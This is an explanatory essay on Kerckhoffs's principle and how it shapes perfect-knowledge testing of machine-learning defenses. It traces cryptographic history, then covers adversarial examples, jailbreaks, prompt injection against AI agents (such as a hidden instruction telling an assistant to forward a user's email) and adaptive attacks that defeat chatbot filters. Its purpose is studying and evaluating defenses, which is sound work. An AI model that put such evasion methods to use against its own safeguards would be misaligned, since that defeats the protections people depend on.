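# Kerckhoffs's principle and perfect-knowledge evaluation of machine-learning defenses

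## Kerckhoffs's principle and the testing of machine-learning defenses

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in cryptography that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The key is a small secret, such as a word or a number, that the correspondents share and can easily replace. Everything else about the cipher, including its design and the machine that carries it out, is its mechanism. Cryptographers use the term "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism, for a system's dependence on keeping its mechanism hidden.

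Researchers who study attacks on machine-learning models have borrowed Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography as a rule for testing defenses. For example, to test a filter that should stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers, testers attack it with full knowledge of how it works. Defenses often do badly in such tests. Whether this reflects a flaw in the defense or in the test depends on how well the principle applies outside cryptography.

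### An army's cipher

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published his article on military ciphers in two parts in 1883. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), cryptographers at the time mainly wanted a secure way to use the telegraph. The French army gave ciphers to its commanders-in-chief and hardly anyone else, but some generals wanted every regiment and outpost to have one. Kerckhoffs explained in *La cryptographie militaire* that this wider use changes the problem. A few people who exchange letters for a short while can agree on almost any ingenious trick, but an army needs one method that many officers can use indefinitely, and those officers cannot renegotiate it during a campaign.

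Kerckhoffs had a low opinion of the ciphers then in use. He wrote that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the War Ministry on a Sunday, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try to decipher the message without it. The officer succeeded in a few hours.

Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a military cipher. Three of them caused no argument: the cipher should suit the telegraph, one person should be able to carry and operate it, and it should be easy to use under strain. He also wanted it to be unbreakable in practice, if not in mathematics. The second requirement on his list, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. The next is that correspondents must be able to pass on and remember the key without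 written notes, and to change it whenever they like. The second requirement depends on this one because, if the enemy may have everything except the key, security depends entirely on the key, and an army that cannot change a stolen key can no longer use the cipher securely.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of tables, code books and machines, and he worried about how many people would hold them. He argued that even without a treacherous clerk, a code book carried by enough officers might be compromised in any engagement that one of them fought in. He recalled that in Napoleon's Spanish war a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lerida and Mequinenza. Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the army to give up its code dictionary. He also rejected a cipher that seemed to him unbreakable, a metal plate with cut-out windows that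 the Austrian colonel Fleissner had perfected, mainly because it required secrecy, though it also had some practical drawbacks.

Kerckhoffs was less confident about keys than his followers have been. He wrote that the ability to change them was essential, but that an army would be wrong to count on it through the upheavals of a long campaign. The easily replaced key was therefore partly a hope even in 1883, and in machine learning it is also hard to say what the key would be.

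### "The enemy knows the system"

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, made the rule an assumption of a mathematical theory. He described a cipher as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ. The key i, chosen with probability pᵢ, selects the transformation Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that the enemy "knows the system being used", meaning the whole family of transformations and all the probabilities, but not which key was chosen.

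Kerckhoffs had conceded that no cipher could meet his requirements and be mathematically unbreakable. Shannon proved that even an enemy who knows the system can learn nothing from a cryptogram, provided that there are at least as many possible keys as possible messages. This requires keys far too long for any officer to use from memory, but it shows that a defender can succeed even when the enemy is assumed to know the system.

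Shannon expected readers to call it unrealistic to assume that a codebreaker knows which cipher is in use, since this is often not the case. He answered that a codebreaker who cannot tell whether a message comes from a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher (which switches between several alphabets) can treat the type of cipher as part of the key and assign each type a probability. Keeping the type secret adds little. A simple substitution cipher has 26! possible keys, which is about 88 bits, and hiding which of three types is in use adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

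A truly new cipher would not be on the codebreaker's list, so Shannon gave a different reason for assuming that the enemy knows the system. He called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. Calling it safe is a judgment about which errors are worse, but evidence can count for or against the forecast that the enemy will eventually learn the system.

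In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the rule from ciphers to computer systems and called it "open design" (page reproduced in Levchenko's 2017 lecture slides, *Principles*). They argued that protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, rather than on attackers' ignorance. If the mechanism is separate from the keys, many reviewers can examine it without endangering anyone, and a skeptical user can check whether the system is good enough. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

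### A secret cipher and a public one

Much of the case for Kerckhoffs's principle is that a lost key is easier to replace than an exposed mechanism, because only the key has to change. Every copy of a device contains the mechanism, so many people have the chance to take it apart. If one of them succeeds, all users lose their protection together, and the manufacturer has to design, test and distribute a replacement.

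The MIFARE Classic, a contactless smart card from NXP Semiconductors, is a well-documented example. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) reported that about 200 million of these cards were in use, some 85 percent of the contactless market, including London's Oyster card and the Dutch transit card. The cards protected their data with a cipher that had a 48-bit key and a design that NXP kept secret. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues presented a mostly automated method for reconstructing the cipher from microscope photographs of the sliced chip, which challenged engineers' common belief that reconstructing a cipher from hardware alone would cost too much. Garcia and colleagues instead studied the radio traffic between cards and readers, using a device that cost about 40 euros. A description of a similar NXP cipher,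 already on the Internet, helped them guess the structure. They could then recover a secret key from one or two exchanges with a genuine reader, in less than a second on ordinary hardware, and they carried out their attacks on the London and Dutch systems.

The exposure led the Dutch government to reconsider the card for its nationwide transit system, as *Mifare Cipher Exposed* reported in January 2008. NXP went to court to stop publication of the later research and lost, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*.

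The cipher was weak as well as secret, so the case does not isolate the effect of secrecy. A strong cipher would have stayed secure even after its design was recovered with a microscope. The attack also did not give everyone free travel, because transit operators ran central systems that looked for cloned cards, as Garcia and colleagues pointed out. But NXP had strong commercial reasons to keep the design secret and still failed, and the cipher was built into the chips of cards that people already carried.

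HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a public competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where anyone could read the specification and look for flaws. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years. On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher, who was not a specialist in this kind of cryptography. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

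HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognizing a disguised lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with very many dimensions. The model found a symmetry of HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited, which roughly halves the scheme's effective key strength. For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a challenge for attackers, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Attacks on the larger versions remain impractical. The designers, who had seen the attack in June, withdrew HAWK from the competition on July 29 (The Hacker News, 2026).

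Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, denies that the attack broke the scheme completely. He says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that people could still use it securely, but only in a form too inefficient to compete. Three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and a human reached similar results later the same week. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by an outside cryptographer, observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. Reviewers therefore could have found the attack during two years of open review but missed it.

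Even so, the flaw eliminated the designers' candidate without harming users, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, since HAWK was in a contest that gives cryptographers a reason to attack the entries. A published design that nobody reads gets no such scrutiny, and publication doesn't guarantee that someone will find a flaw before deployment.

### Assuming disclosure and practicing it

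People use Kerckhoffs's name to demand either that designers build a system as if its mechanism were public or that they actually publish the mechanism. The principle in its usual form requires only the first. Petitcolas's definition says that everything apart from the key "should be considered public knowledge", and a designer can meet that standard while keeping the plans secret.

Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone accepted open design, especially people accustomed to military security. These people generally agreed that a mechanism must not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still have kept the design secret, because secrecy can make a break-in harder and raise the risk of detection. Kerckhoffs wanted publication, and urged the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, students could describe to anyone,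 and neighboring countries could freely copy. The argument that openness improves systems because more people look for flaws also requires publication, or at least a wide circle of reviewers.

Testing a defense against an informed attacker requires much less disclosure than publishing it. A company can show the design of its filter to a few testers under a confidentiality agreement, let them attack it with full knowledge, and publish none of the details. The belief that publishing a defense is reckless is therefore not, by itself, a reason to object to testing it this way.

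### What machine-learning researchers test

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on image classifiers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an *adversarial example* as an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output. For example, an attacker might change a picture of a cat too faintly for a person to notice, but enough that the classifier labels it a truck. Researchers usually cap the size of the change. If x is the original picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, then an altered picture x′ counts as an adversarial example when D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y, where D measures how far apart two pictures are and ε is the most that the attacker may change. Under one common choice of D, no single pixel may change by more than ε.

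A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as a forbidden request presented as fiction. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material the model will read while working for someone else. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions for an AI assistant to forward its user's email. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but typically the victim in a prompt injection.

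A *defense* is any change to a model, or any component around it, meant to stop attackers from making the model misbehave. For example, a second model that reads a chatbot's answers and blocks the dangerous ones is a defense.

No defense stops every attacker, so its designers need to state a *threat model*, which specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker it should withstand. For example, the designers of a malware detector might assume that the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless, can rewrite the program as long as it still does its damage, can submit a thousand versions, and cannot inspect the detector's internals. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, the claim that a defense works is either impossible or trivial to refute.

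An attacker with *white-box* access has the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model. An attacker with *black-box* access can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of an online chat service. Such a customer can still, for instance, build an attack on a downloaded model and then try it on the service, which researchers call a *transfer attack*. The customer may also have read a paper that describes the service's defense in detail. Access to the parameters and knowledge of the defense are separate, since an attacker can have either one without the other, and arguments about realism go wrong when they confuse the two.

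An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker designs or tunes against the particular defense under test. Carlini and colleagues give a typical example. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the model's gradient, which indicates how its error changes as each pixel changes. Some defenses distort the gradient, so a standard attack fails. Images that fool the classifier still exist, and an attacker who understands the defense can find them, for example by querying the model many times and using its answers to work out how to change the image.

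A *zero-knowledge attacker* does not know that the defense exists. (The term is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography.) At the other extreme, in *perfect-knowledge evaluation*, testers give the attacker the defense's mechanism and parameters and withhold only the randomness that the defense generates anew for each input.

*Robust accuracy* is the percentage of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. If it labels 95 of 100 pictures correctly, but only 40 after an attacker has altered them within the permitted limit, its robust accuracy is 40 percent. Ideally, a picture would count only if the classifier labeled every permitted alteration of it correctly. Testers can seldom check them all, so they run the best attacks they have and count the pictures the classifier still labels correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy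 for the pictures tested.

*Attack success rate* is the share of either attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. A paper may report either one, and the two figures can differ widely. If testers make ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests, the success rate is 5 percent per attempt and 30 percent per request.

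These figures can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Imagine a filter that stops 95 of 100 jailbreaks that testers collected from the Internet, but only 10 of 100 that an expert wrote after studying the filter's design. Both figures are accurate. A company that relies on the first assumes that its attackers will stay ignorant of the design for as long as the filter is in use, an assumption Shannon advised against. If it relies on the second instead, it may discard a filter that would have stopped nearly all its actual attackers, and it also has to pay the expert. Cryptographers could be strict about ciphers because a secret key can still protect a cipher when everything else about it is known. A machine-learning defense may have no equivalent of a key, so testers have to decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has.

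## How the principle entered machine learning: the texts

Papers on machine learning have invoked Kerckhoffs's principle, by name or as general security practice, to justify four assumptions about the attacker. The weakest is that the attacker knows which learning algorithm the defender uses. Later papers added that the attacker knows the parameters the algorithm has learned, designs an attack for the particular defense, and has ample computing power to carry it out. Kerckhoffs's 1883 article supports some of these assumptions much better than others.

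### The attacker knows the algorithm

Early uses of machine learning against human opponents included spam filtering and intrusion detection, where a program learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified the possible attacks on such programs. It didn't mention Kerckhoffs, but it called it "standard security practice" to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. This assumption makes the defender's task harder, because an attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen inputs, while one who has no idea how the detector separates normal from suspicious traffic may have to try a number proportional to the whole space of possible inputs.

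Barreno and colleagues were undecided about other secrets. Hiding information was almost the only defense they could suggest against attackers who probe a finished detector. They thought a defender might realistically hide which features of the traffic the detector examines, at least in a system with few deployments, but they doubted keeping the training data secret would help much. They listed the importance of secrecy as an open research question.

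Their exception for systems with few deployments fits Kerckhoffs's distinction between a cipher used by a few correspondents and one used by an army. A spam filter that anyone can download is like the army's cipher, while a detector that one bank builds for its own network is closer to the correspondents' cipher. Programmers who leave the bank could still disclose how the detector works.

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) used Kerckhoffs's principle to design an intrusion detector. They worried that attackers could learn how a detector models normal traffic and then disguise an attack to match. They proposed giving each installation a secret key that would make it different enough from the others that an attacker could not imitate normal traffic without knowing the key. This early use of the principle was about designing detectors with a key, and had little to do with how to test detectors without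 one.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares three authors with the 2006 paper, named Kerckhoffs where the earlier paper had not. It took his principle to mean that security should not rest on "unrealistic expectations of secrecy". This is a looser rule than his, because it lets a defender count on any secret that can realistically be kept. Huang, Joseph and colleagues advised designers to assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, just as cryptographers assume that attackers know the encryption algorithm. A designer might keep the choice of features secret, but many features are so common that attackers can guess them. They thought it more reasonable to assume that the training data stay secret, since many organizations already protect their users' data for other reasons.

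Huang and colleagues also warned against assuming that the attacker knows too much. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can reconstruct the classifier exactly, and they thought a model of such an attacker "may be overly pessimistic". In their own work they compared attackers with different amounts of knowledge. One experiment tested a detector for floods of malicious traffic on a large network. The attackers added junk traffic while the detector was learning, so that a later flood would seem normal. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of the break-in added 10 percent to the average traffic, which raised the share of floods that escaped detection from 3.67 to 28 percent. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. They acknowledged that nobody could have such knowledge, and used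 this attacker only to find the limits of the method.

### The attacker knows the parameters

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) assumed that the attacker knows both the algorithm and the model it has learned, but they cited Kerckhoffs only for the first. They stated his principle as the rule that a security tool "must not depend on keeping its operational functionality secret", and concluded that the attacker knows which algorithm is running and how it works. They conceded that the training data or the learned model might be harder to obtain, but argued that an attacker can listen to the same traffic as the detector and so collect approximately the same data. They therefore assumed that the attacker has "precise knowledge of the trained model" at every moment.

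Going from approximate data to a precise model is a simplification, but a fairly harmless one here, because this detector learns little more than an average, and two people who average large samples of the same traffic will get nearly the same result. The argument would not apply to a large neural network, because two training runs on identical data can produce quite different parameters.

The detector represents each piece of traffic as a point x and computes the center of the n points in its memory, c = (1/n) Σ xᵢ. It raises an alarm when x is more than a fixed radius r from the center (‖x − c‖ > r). Because the detector keeps learning from the traffic it accepts, an attacker can move the center toward an attack that the detector would currently catch. The best way is to keep sending points just inside the boundary, in the direction of the planned attack. In the simplest version of the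 detector, each such point moves the center by r/n, so moving it k radii takes kn points. With a memory of 1,000 points, a shift of five radii takes 5,000 points.

Barreno and colleagues had analyzed a similar detector that never discards old data. Each new point then counts for less than the one before, so an attacker with equally complete knowledge needs at least n(eᵏ − 1) points to move the center by k radii, where n is the number of points at the start. For the same shift of five radii, starting from 1,000 points, the attacker needs about 147,000. The drawback is that the detector also adapts ever more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov found that, even for a detector that does discard old data, there can be a strict limit on how far the center will move if the attacker supplies only a limited share of the traffic or must avoid causing too many false alarms. A defense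 can therefore hold against an attacker who knows everything about it, provided that something else restricts what the attacker can do.

Researchers at the University of Cagliari turned these scattered assumptions into a general scheme. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, listed five things an attacker may know: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters, and the classifier's answers to the attacker's queries. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, made perfect knowledge one setting among several. Blaine Nelson, who had worked on both Berkeley papers, co-wrote this one. They called the perfect-knowledge setting "potentially too pessimistic" but useful, because it gives a lower bound on how well the classifier performs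 under attack. They thought it more realistic that the attacker would know the algorithm and learn the rest by sending queries, and they suggested repeating the test with different levels of knowledge where necessary. A designer could still rely on a secret but had to justify doing so.

Kerckhoffs's article does not settle whether the attacker should know a trained model's parameters. He let the enemy have everything except the key, but no part of a trained model is obviously a key. Its parameters can differ from one installation to the next, as keys do. But replacing them may require expensive retraining, and an attacker can learn about them from the model's outputs.

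Authors have drawn opposite conclusions from the principle. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) describes a classifier with a secret component as its key. The attacker may know the architecture and training data and may watch the classifier's outputs, but does not have the key, so the paper excludes white-box attacks. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) states the principle as a rule that a system "should remain secure even if all its information is public". This version makes no exception for a key, and no cipher could satisfy it, since anyone with the key can read the messages. The paper also gives a more practical reason to assume an informed attacker, which is that the design or code of many detectors is already public and attackers may be able to infer or steal the rest.

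In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Nicolas Papernot (2018), then at Google Brain, considered what each of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles would mean for machine learning. Under open design, he argued for assuming that attackers will get a model's parameters or something nearly as good, because hiding the model brings little security. An insider may leak it, or someone who owns a device that contains it may reverse-engineer the software. Even if neither happens, an attacker can send the model many inputs, train a substitute on its outputs, and look for attacks on the substitute. These attacks often work on the original too, because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

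The first reason is essentially Kerckhoffs's worry about captured code books. It applies more strongly to a model on millions of phones than to one that never leaves a company's servers. The second is an empirical claim, and whether it holds has turned out to depend on the models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or transferring money. Prompt injections they optimized on small open-weight models did not transfer to OpenAI's GPT-5, and they concluded that needing access to the target itself was still a real barrier for attackers.

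Hofer and colleagues also distinguished knowledge of the design from knowledge of the parameters. They cited Kerckhoffs for the assumption that the attacker knows the agent's design, including its prompt templates and the tools it can call. They treated access to the model's weights and knowledge of the exact task the user will give the agent as separate matters. This is closer to the 1883 text than the blanket assumption of perfect knowledge, since it applies the principle to the design and leaves the parameters to be argued case by case.

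### The attacker designs the attack for the defense

An attacker can know a defense thoroughly and still use an attack that does not suit it. This became a practical problem when deep learning led to many new defenses for image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier. Following earlier work by Biggio's group, it tested them against attackers with zero, limited, and perfect knowledge. The limited-knowledge attacker knew the type of detector and how it was trained, and could train a similar one to practice on.

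(The terms vary. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, apply "zero-knowledge" to an attacker who can query a system without knowing its exact features, algorithm or data. They add that even this attacker knows something, for example that a system for recognizing animals must have learned from pictures of animals.)

To attack a detector whose parameters they knew, Carlini and Wagner had to write a loss function, a formula that scores each candidate image, for the attack program to minimize. The formula had to give low scores to images that both fooled the classifier and got past the detector. They found that the obvious formula often made a detector look much more robust than it was. A tester who knew every parameter of a useless detector could therefore run a reasonable attack and still report that the detector worked.

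Carlini and colleagues published evaluation guidelines in 2019 to prevent such mistakes. Their "guiding principle" for a threat model was that the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defense works, and they cited Kerckhoffs for it. Even when the attacker has only black-box access, they considered it unreasonable to expect the defense's algorithm to stay secret. They allowed the defender to withhold a small secret if it was easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. The guidelines cover only white-box testing, on the grounds that a defense that survives it will also survive attackers with less access, while the reverse does not hold.

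Carlini and colleagues saw "no justification" for studying a zero-knowledge attacker. They regarded a defense's success against one as a bare minimum that does not show how it will fare against any other attacker. Others had used a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner to support such tests, but the two had included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against an opponent who was not trying to evade them. According to the guidelines, they regretted not having made this clear and discouraged others from citing the paper this way.

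Most of the guidelines concern how to attack well. Researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defenses, so those attacks may well fail against a new defense for reasons other than its robustness. Carlini and colleagues therefore told testers to ask what attack could defeat the defense, and then to try it. They also included checks for a badly run attack. The attack should succeed more often when it can change the image more, and with very large changes the classifier should do no better than guessing. An attack that uses the model's gradient should also beat one that does not, because it has more information. If it does worse, the defense has probably distorted the gradient.

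Experiments by Hofer and colleagues show why the last check still matters. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a gradient-based white-box attack, which used the model's weights, succeeded in 24.1 percent of attempts. An attack that used another language model to write and revise the injections, based only on the agent's responses, succeeded in 45.2 percent. The researchers attributed the weaker result to the gradient-based method being unstable at practical computing budgets. Testers who relied on the white-box attack alone would have thought the agent much safer than it was.

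Kerckhoffs's article supports the tailored attack indirectly, since assuming that the enemy has captured a cipher machine would have little point if the enemy did not then study it. But Kerckhoffs was writing about real enemies, while a machine-learning tester has to play the enemy, often against a defense the tester invented. The instruction to try hard to break the defense is a rule of experimental method, needed because researchers easily fool themselves.

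The guidelines also cover researchers who have no enemy in mind and attack a model to find out how badly it could fail by accident. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have only about a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it. These researchers use full knowledge of the model because it makes the search more effective, regardless of whether an outsider could obtain it. For security work, Carlini and colleagues were less absolute than their guiding principle suggests. They accepted that a spam detector whose attackers cannot directly access the model needs a very different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system, and they told those attacking a defense to stay within its stated threat model.

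They did, however, ask researchers to release their code and trained models so that others could check the results. This goes further than assuming that the attacker has the code and models. In one earlier study of published defenses, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them.

### The attacker has ample resources

The guidelines asked testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack requires. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who broke twelve defenses for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), extended this idea to computing power. They cited Kerckhoffs once for an attacker who adapts to the defense's design, and again for the assumption that the attacker has "sufficient computational power". They said they wanted to learn whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. A defense might survive a test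 with a small computing budget only because the attacker was weak.

The second citation attributes too much to Kerckhoffs, whose principle concerns what the enemy knows. His article comes closest to addressing the enemy's resources in a separate requirement, that the cipher be unbreakable in practice if not in mathematics. This rules out a cipher that a staff officer can solve in a few hours, but leaves open that an enemy with unlimited means might succeed. Shannon would have been a better source for unlimited computing power, since his proof of perfect secrecy holds however much the enemy can calculate. Most ciphers in use, though, lack that protection and depend on the amount of computation needed to break them.

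Nasr and colleagues accepted that a defense may rely on computational difficulty if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver, but not if a cluster of graphics processors could break it in 24 hours. This distinction is sound for anyone who wants a guarantee like a cipher's, but less helpful to a company that wants to know whether an attack would be worth the attacker's money.

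Saltzer and Schroeder also addressed that question, with a principle they called the work factor. Designers should compare the cost of getting around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Papernot gave the example of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Making them too hard for a machine makes little sense when an attacker can cheaply pay people to solve them. He observed that most recent work on machine-learning security had stopped considering the attacker's costs, probably because so much of it dealt with images, which an attacker can alter almost instantly and at will. Each attack may cost more in intrusion detection.

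By this standard, a day of computing can be a serious obstacle or a trivial one. A spammer who needed that much computing for every message would soon go out of business, but a thief would hardly notice the expense if it produced a prompt injection he could use against thousands of people's email assistants.

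## Theory: what assuming perfect knowledge guarantees

### More knowledge, more attacks

An attacker who learns how a defense works can use new attacks as well as every attack that was available before. An attacker who always picks the best option will therefore be at least as successful with this knowledge as without it. The main theoretical argument for perfect-knowledge evaluation is that a defense that withstands the best attack of someone who knows everything about it also withstands attackers who know less.

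Let A(K) be the set of attacks that an attacker with knowledge K could carry out, and let s(a) be the success rate of attack a. If K′ includes everything in K, then A(K′) includes everything in A(K), so the highest s(a) in A(K′) is at least as high as the highest in A(K).

For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues express the worst case as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(f(x′), y) ],

where the maximum runs over every altered picture x′ within the permitted distance ε of the original x, L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and E takes the average over pictures x and their correct labels y. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the formula gives the share of pictures that at least one permitted alteration would cause the classifier to mislabel. The attacker's knowledge appears nowhere in it. A harmful alteration counts whether the attacker would find it by studying the parameters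 or by sheer luck.

The guarantee holds only if the two attackers differ only in what they know. A classifier that withstands an all-knowing attacker who can change each pixel slightly may still fail against an ignorant attacker who can rotate the picture. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, and that robustness within those limits does not imply robustness outside them.

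The worst case can also be far worse than anything that will happen. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) considered a self-driving car. An attacker with perfect information and unlimited computing power could alter every image that the car's camera might receive on any trip, which they called highly unrealistic. They therefore penalized their attacker slightly for altering images.

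A better worst case also doesn't always mean a better defense in practice. Suppose informed attackers beat filter A in 60 percent of attempts and filter B in 80 percent, while ignorant attackers beat A in 50 percent and B in 5 percent. Filter A has the better guarantee, but a company would be much safer with B as long as its attackers stayed ignorant.

### What a finite search leaves out

A test covers only a tiny fraction of the permitted alterations. A 32-by-32-pixel color picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If an attacker may raise or lower each by up to 8 steps, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² possible alterations, a number with almost 3,800 digits.

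The success rate that testers measure is therefore at most the true worst case. So is the success rate of real attackers, and either rate could be the higher one. If the worst case is 70 percent, a test might find 20 percent and real attackers might later achieve 60 percent. The guarantee applies to the best attack that an informed attacker could make, which the testers may not have found. Their test proves very little unless their attack succeeds, in which case it proves that the defense can fail.

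A mathematical proof can guarantee a minimum level of worst-case robustness by showing that no permitted alteration of a picture will change the classifier's answer. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where researchers could get them. As of 2019, though, the proofs generally covered only the particular pictures checked, and verifying even a modest network often took too much computation. The best defenses without proofs also appeared far more robust than those with proofs, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

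Randomized ensembles show how an informed test can go wrong. A *randomized ensemble* contains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Pinot and colleagues trained an ensemble of two and reported that it kept 55 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, compared with 42 percent for a single classifier trained in the usual way to resist attacks. Their attack had white-box access and accounted for the random choice by following the gradient of the two classifiers' average error.

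Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found the mistake. If moving a picture in one direction fools one classifier and moving it in another direction fools the other, either move would fool the ensemble about half the time. An attack that follows the average may go between the two directions and fool neither classifier. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that this attack can miss harmful alterations even for very simple classifiers. They wrote a new attack that targets the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not make the ensemble more accurate on average.

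Against one ensemble of this type, the new attack lowered the measured robust accuracy from 61.1 to 40.7 percent. A single classifier scored 45.7 percent, so the ensemble, which had seemed much better, was worse. More computing did not make the old attack stronger. When the researchers ran it from ten random starting points and kept the result that scored highest on the attack's own objective, the measured robust accuracy rose to almost 63 percent, because the attack was maximizing the wrong quantity and the extra runs increased that quantity further.

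A white-box attack can also do worse than a black-box one, as in the experiments of Hofer and colleagues or when a defense distorts the gradient. Testers can guard against this by also running black-box attacks and counting a picture as lost if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 pictures and another succeeds on a different 30, at least 60 pictures are vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting and also suggest trying at least 10,000 random alterations of each picture, since random search needs no gradient and may reveal that a cleverer attack is broken. A test that includes all the attacks an ignorant attacker would use cannot make the defense look stronger than those attacks alone would.

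### A secret coin flip

The argument so far concerns a defense with no secrets. Kerckhoffs let the defender keep a key secret, and a simple game illustrates how much a small secret can help. A company has a filter with two settings, and an attacker has two attacks, each beating one setting.

| | Filter on setting A | Filter on setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | attacker wins | company wins |
| Attack 2 | company wins | attacker wins |

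If the company always uses setting A and the attacker knows it, attack 1 wins every time. If the company picks a setting once and keeps it secret, the attacker has an even chance of winning on the first attempt. An attacker who fails then switches to the other attack and wins, so hiding a fixed setting delays the attacker by at most one attempt.

Now suppose the company flips a fair coin for every input and keeps the result secret. Whichever attack the attacker chooses works half the time, and the attacker learns nothing about the next flip from a failure. If the attacker tries ten times, the probability that every attempt fails is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 99.9 percent.

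The coin flip is a one-bit key, which an attacker has an even chance of guessing. A 128-bit key is also chosen at random, but from about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. An attacker who could test a billion billion keys per second for a year would have less than one chance in ten trillion of finding it.

More settings do not necessarily help. If a filter has a thousand settings and each attack beats only one, ten attempts give the attacker about a 1 percent chance of success. If some attack beats half of the settings, a single attempt has a 50 percent chance. Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can often find an alteration that works for a moderate number of random choices, and that it will usually work for the rest. Cipher designers work to make a wrong key useless, but two randomly chosen versions of a classifier may share most of their weaknesses.

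A one-bit secret is more useful when the attacker gets few attempts. If the company closes an attacker's account after one failure, and the attacker can't open another, the coin halves the chance of success. If the company closes the account only after three failures, the attacker succeeds 87.5 percent of the time.

### Publishing the odds

The company can reveal that it uses a fair coin to choose its setting, and the defense works just as well as long as nobody learns how the coin landed. Suppose the company chooses setting A with probability p. An attacker who knows p picks the attack that suits the more likely setting, so the attacker's chance of winning is the larger of p and 1 − p. The company does best with p = 1/2, which limits the attacker to winning half the time. Game theorists call this a *minimax* strategy because it minimizes the opponent's maximum chance of winning. Shannon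 made the same distinction when he assumed that the enemy knows the probability of every key but not which key was chosen.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved a general result of this kind. Let μ be the probabilities with which a defender chooses among classifiers f_θ. They measure the loss as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max E_{θ∼μ} L(f_θ(x′), y) ],

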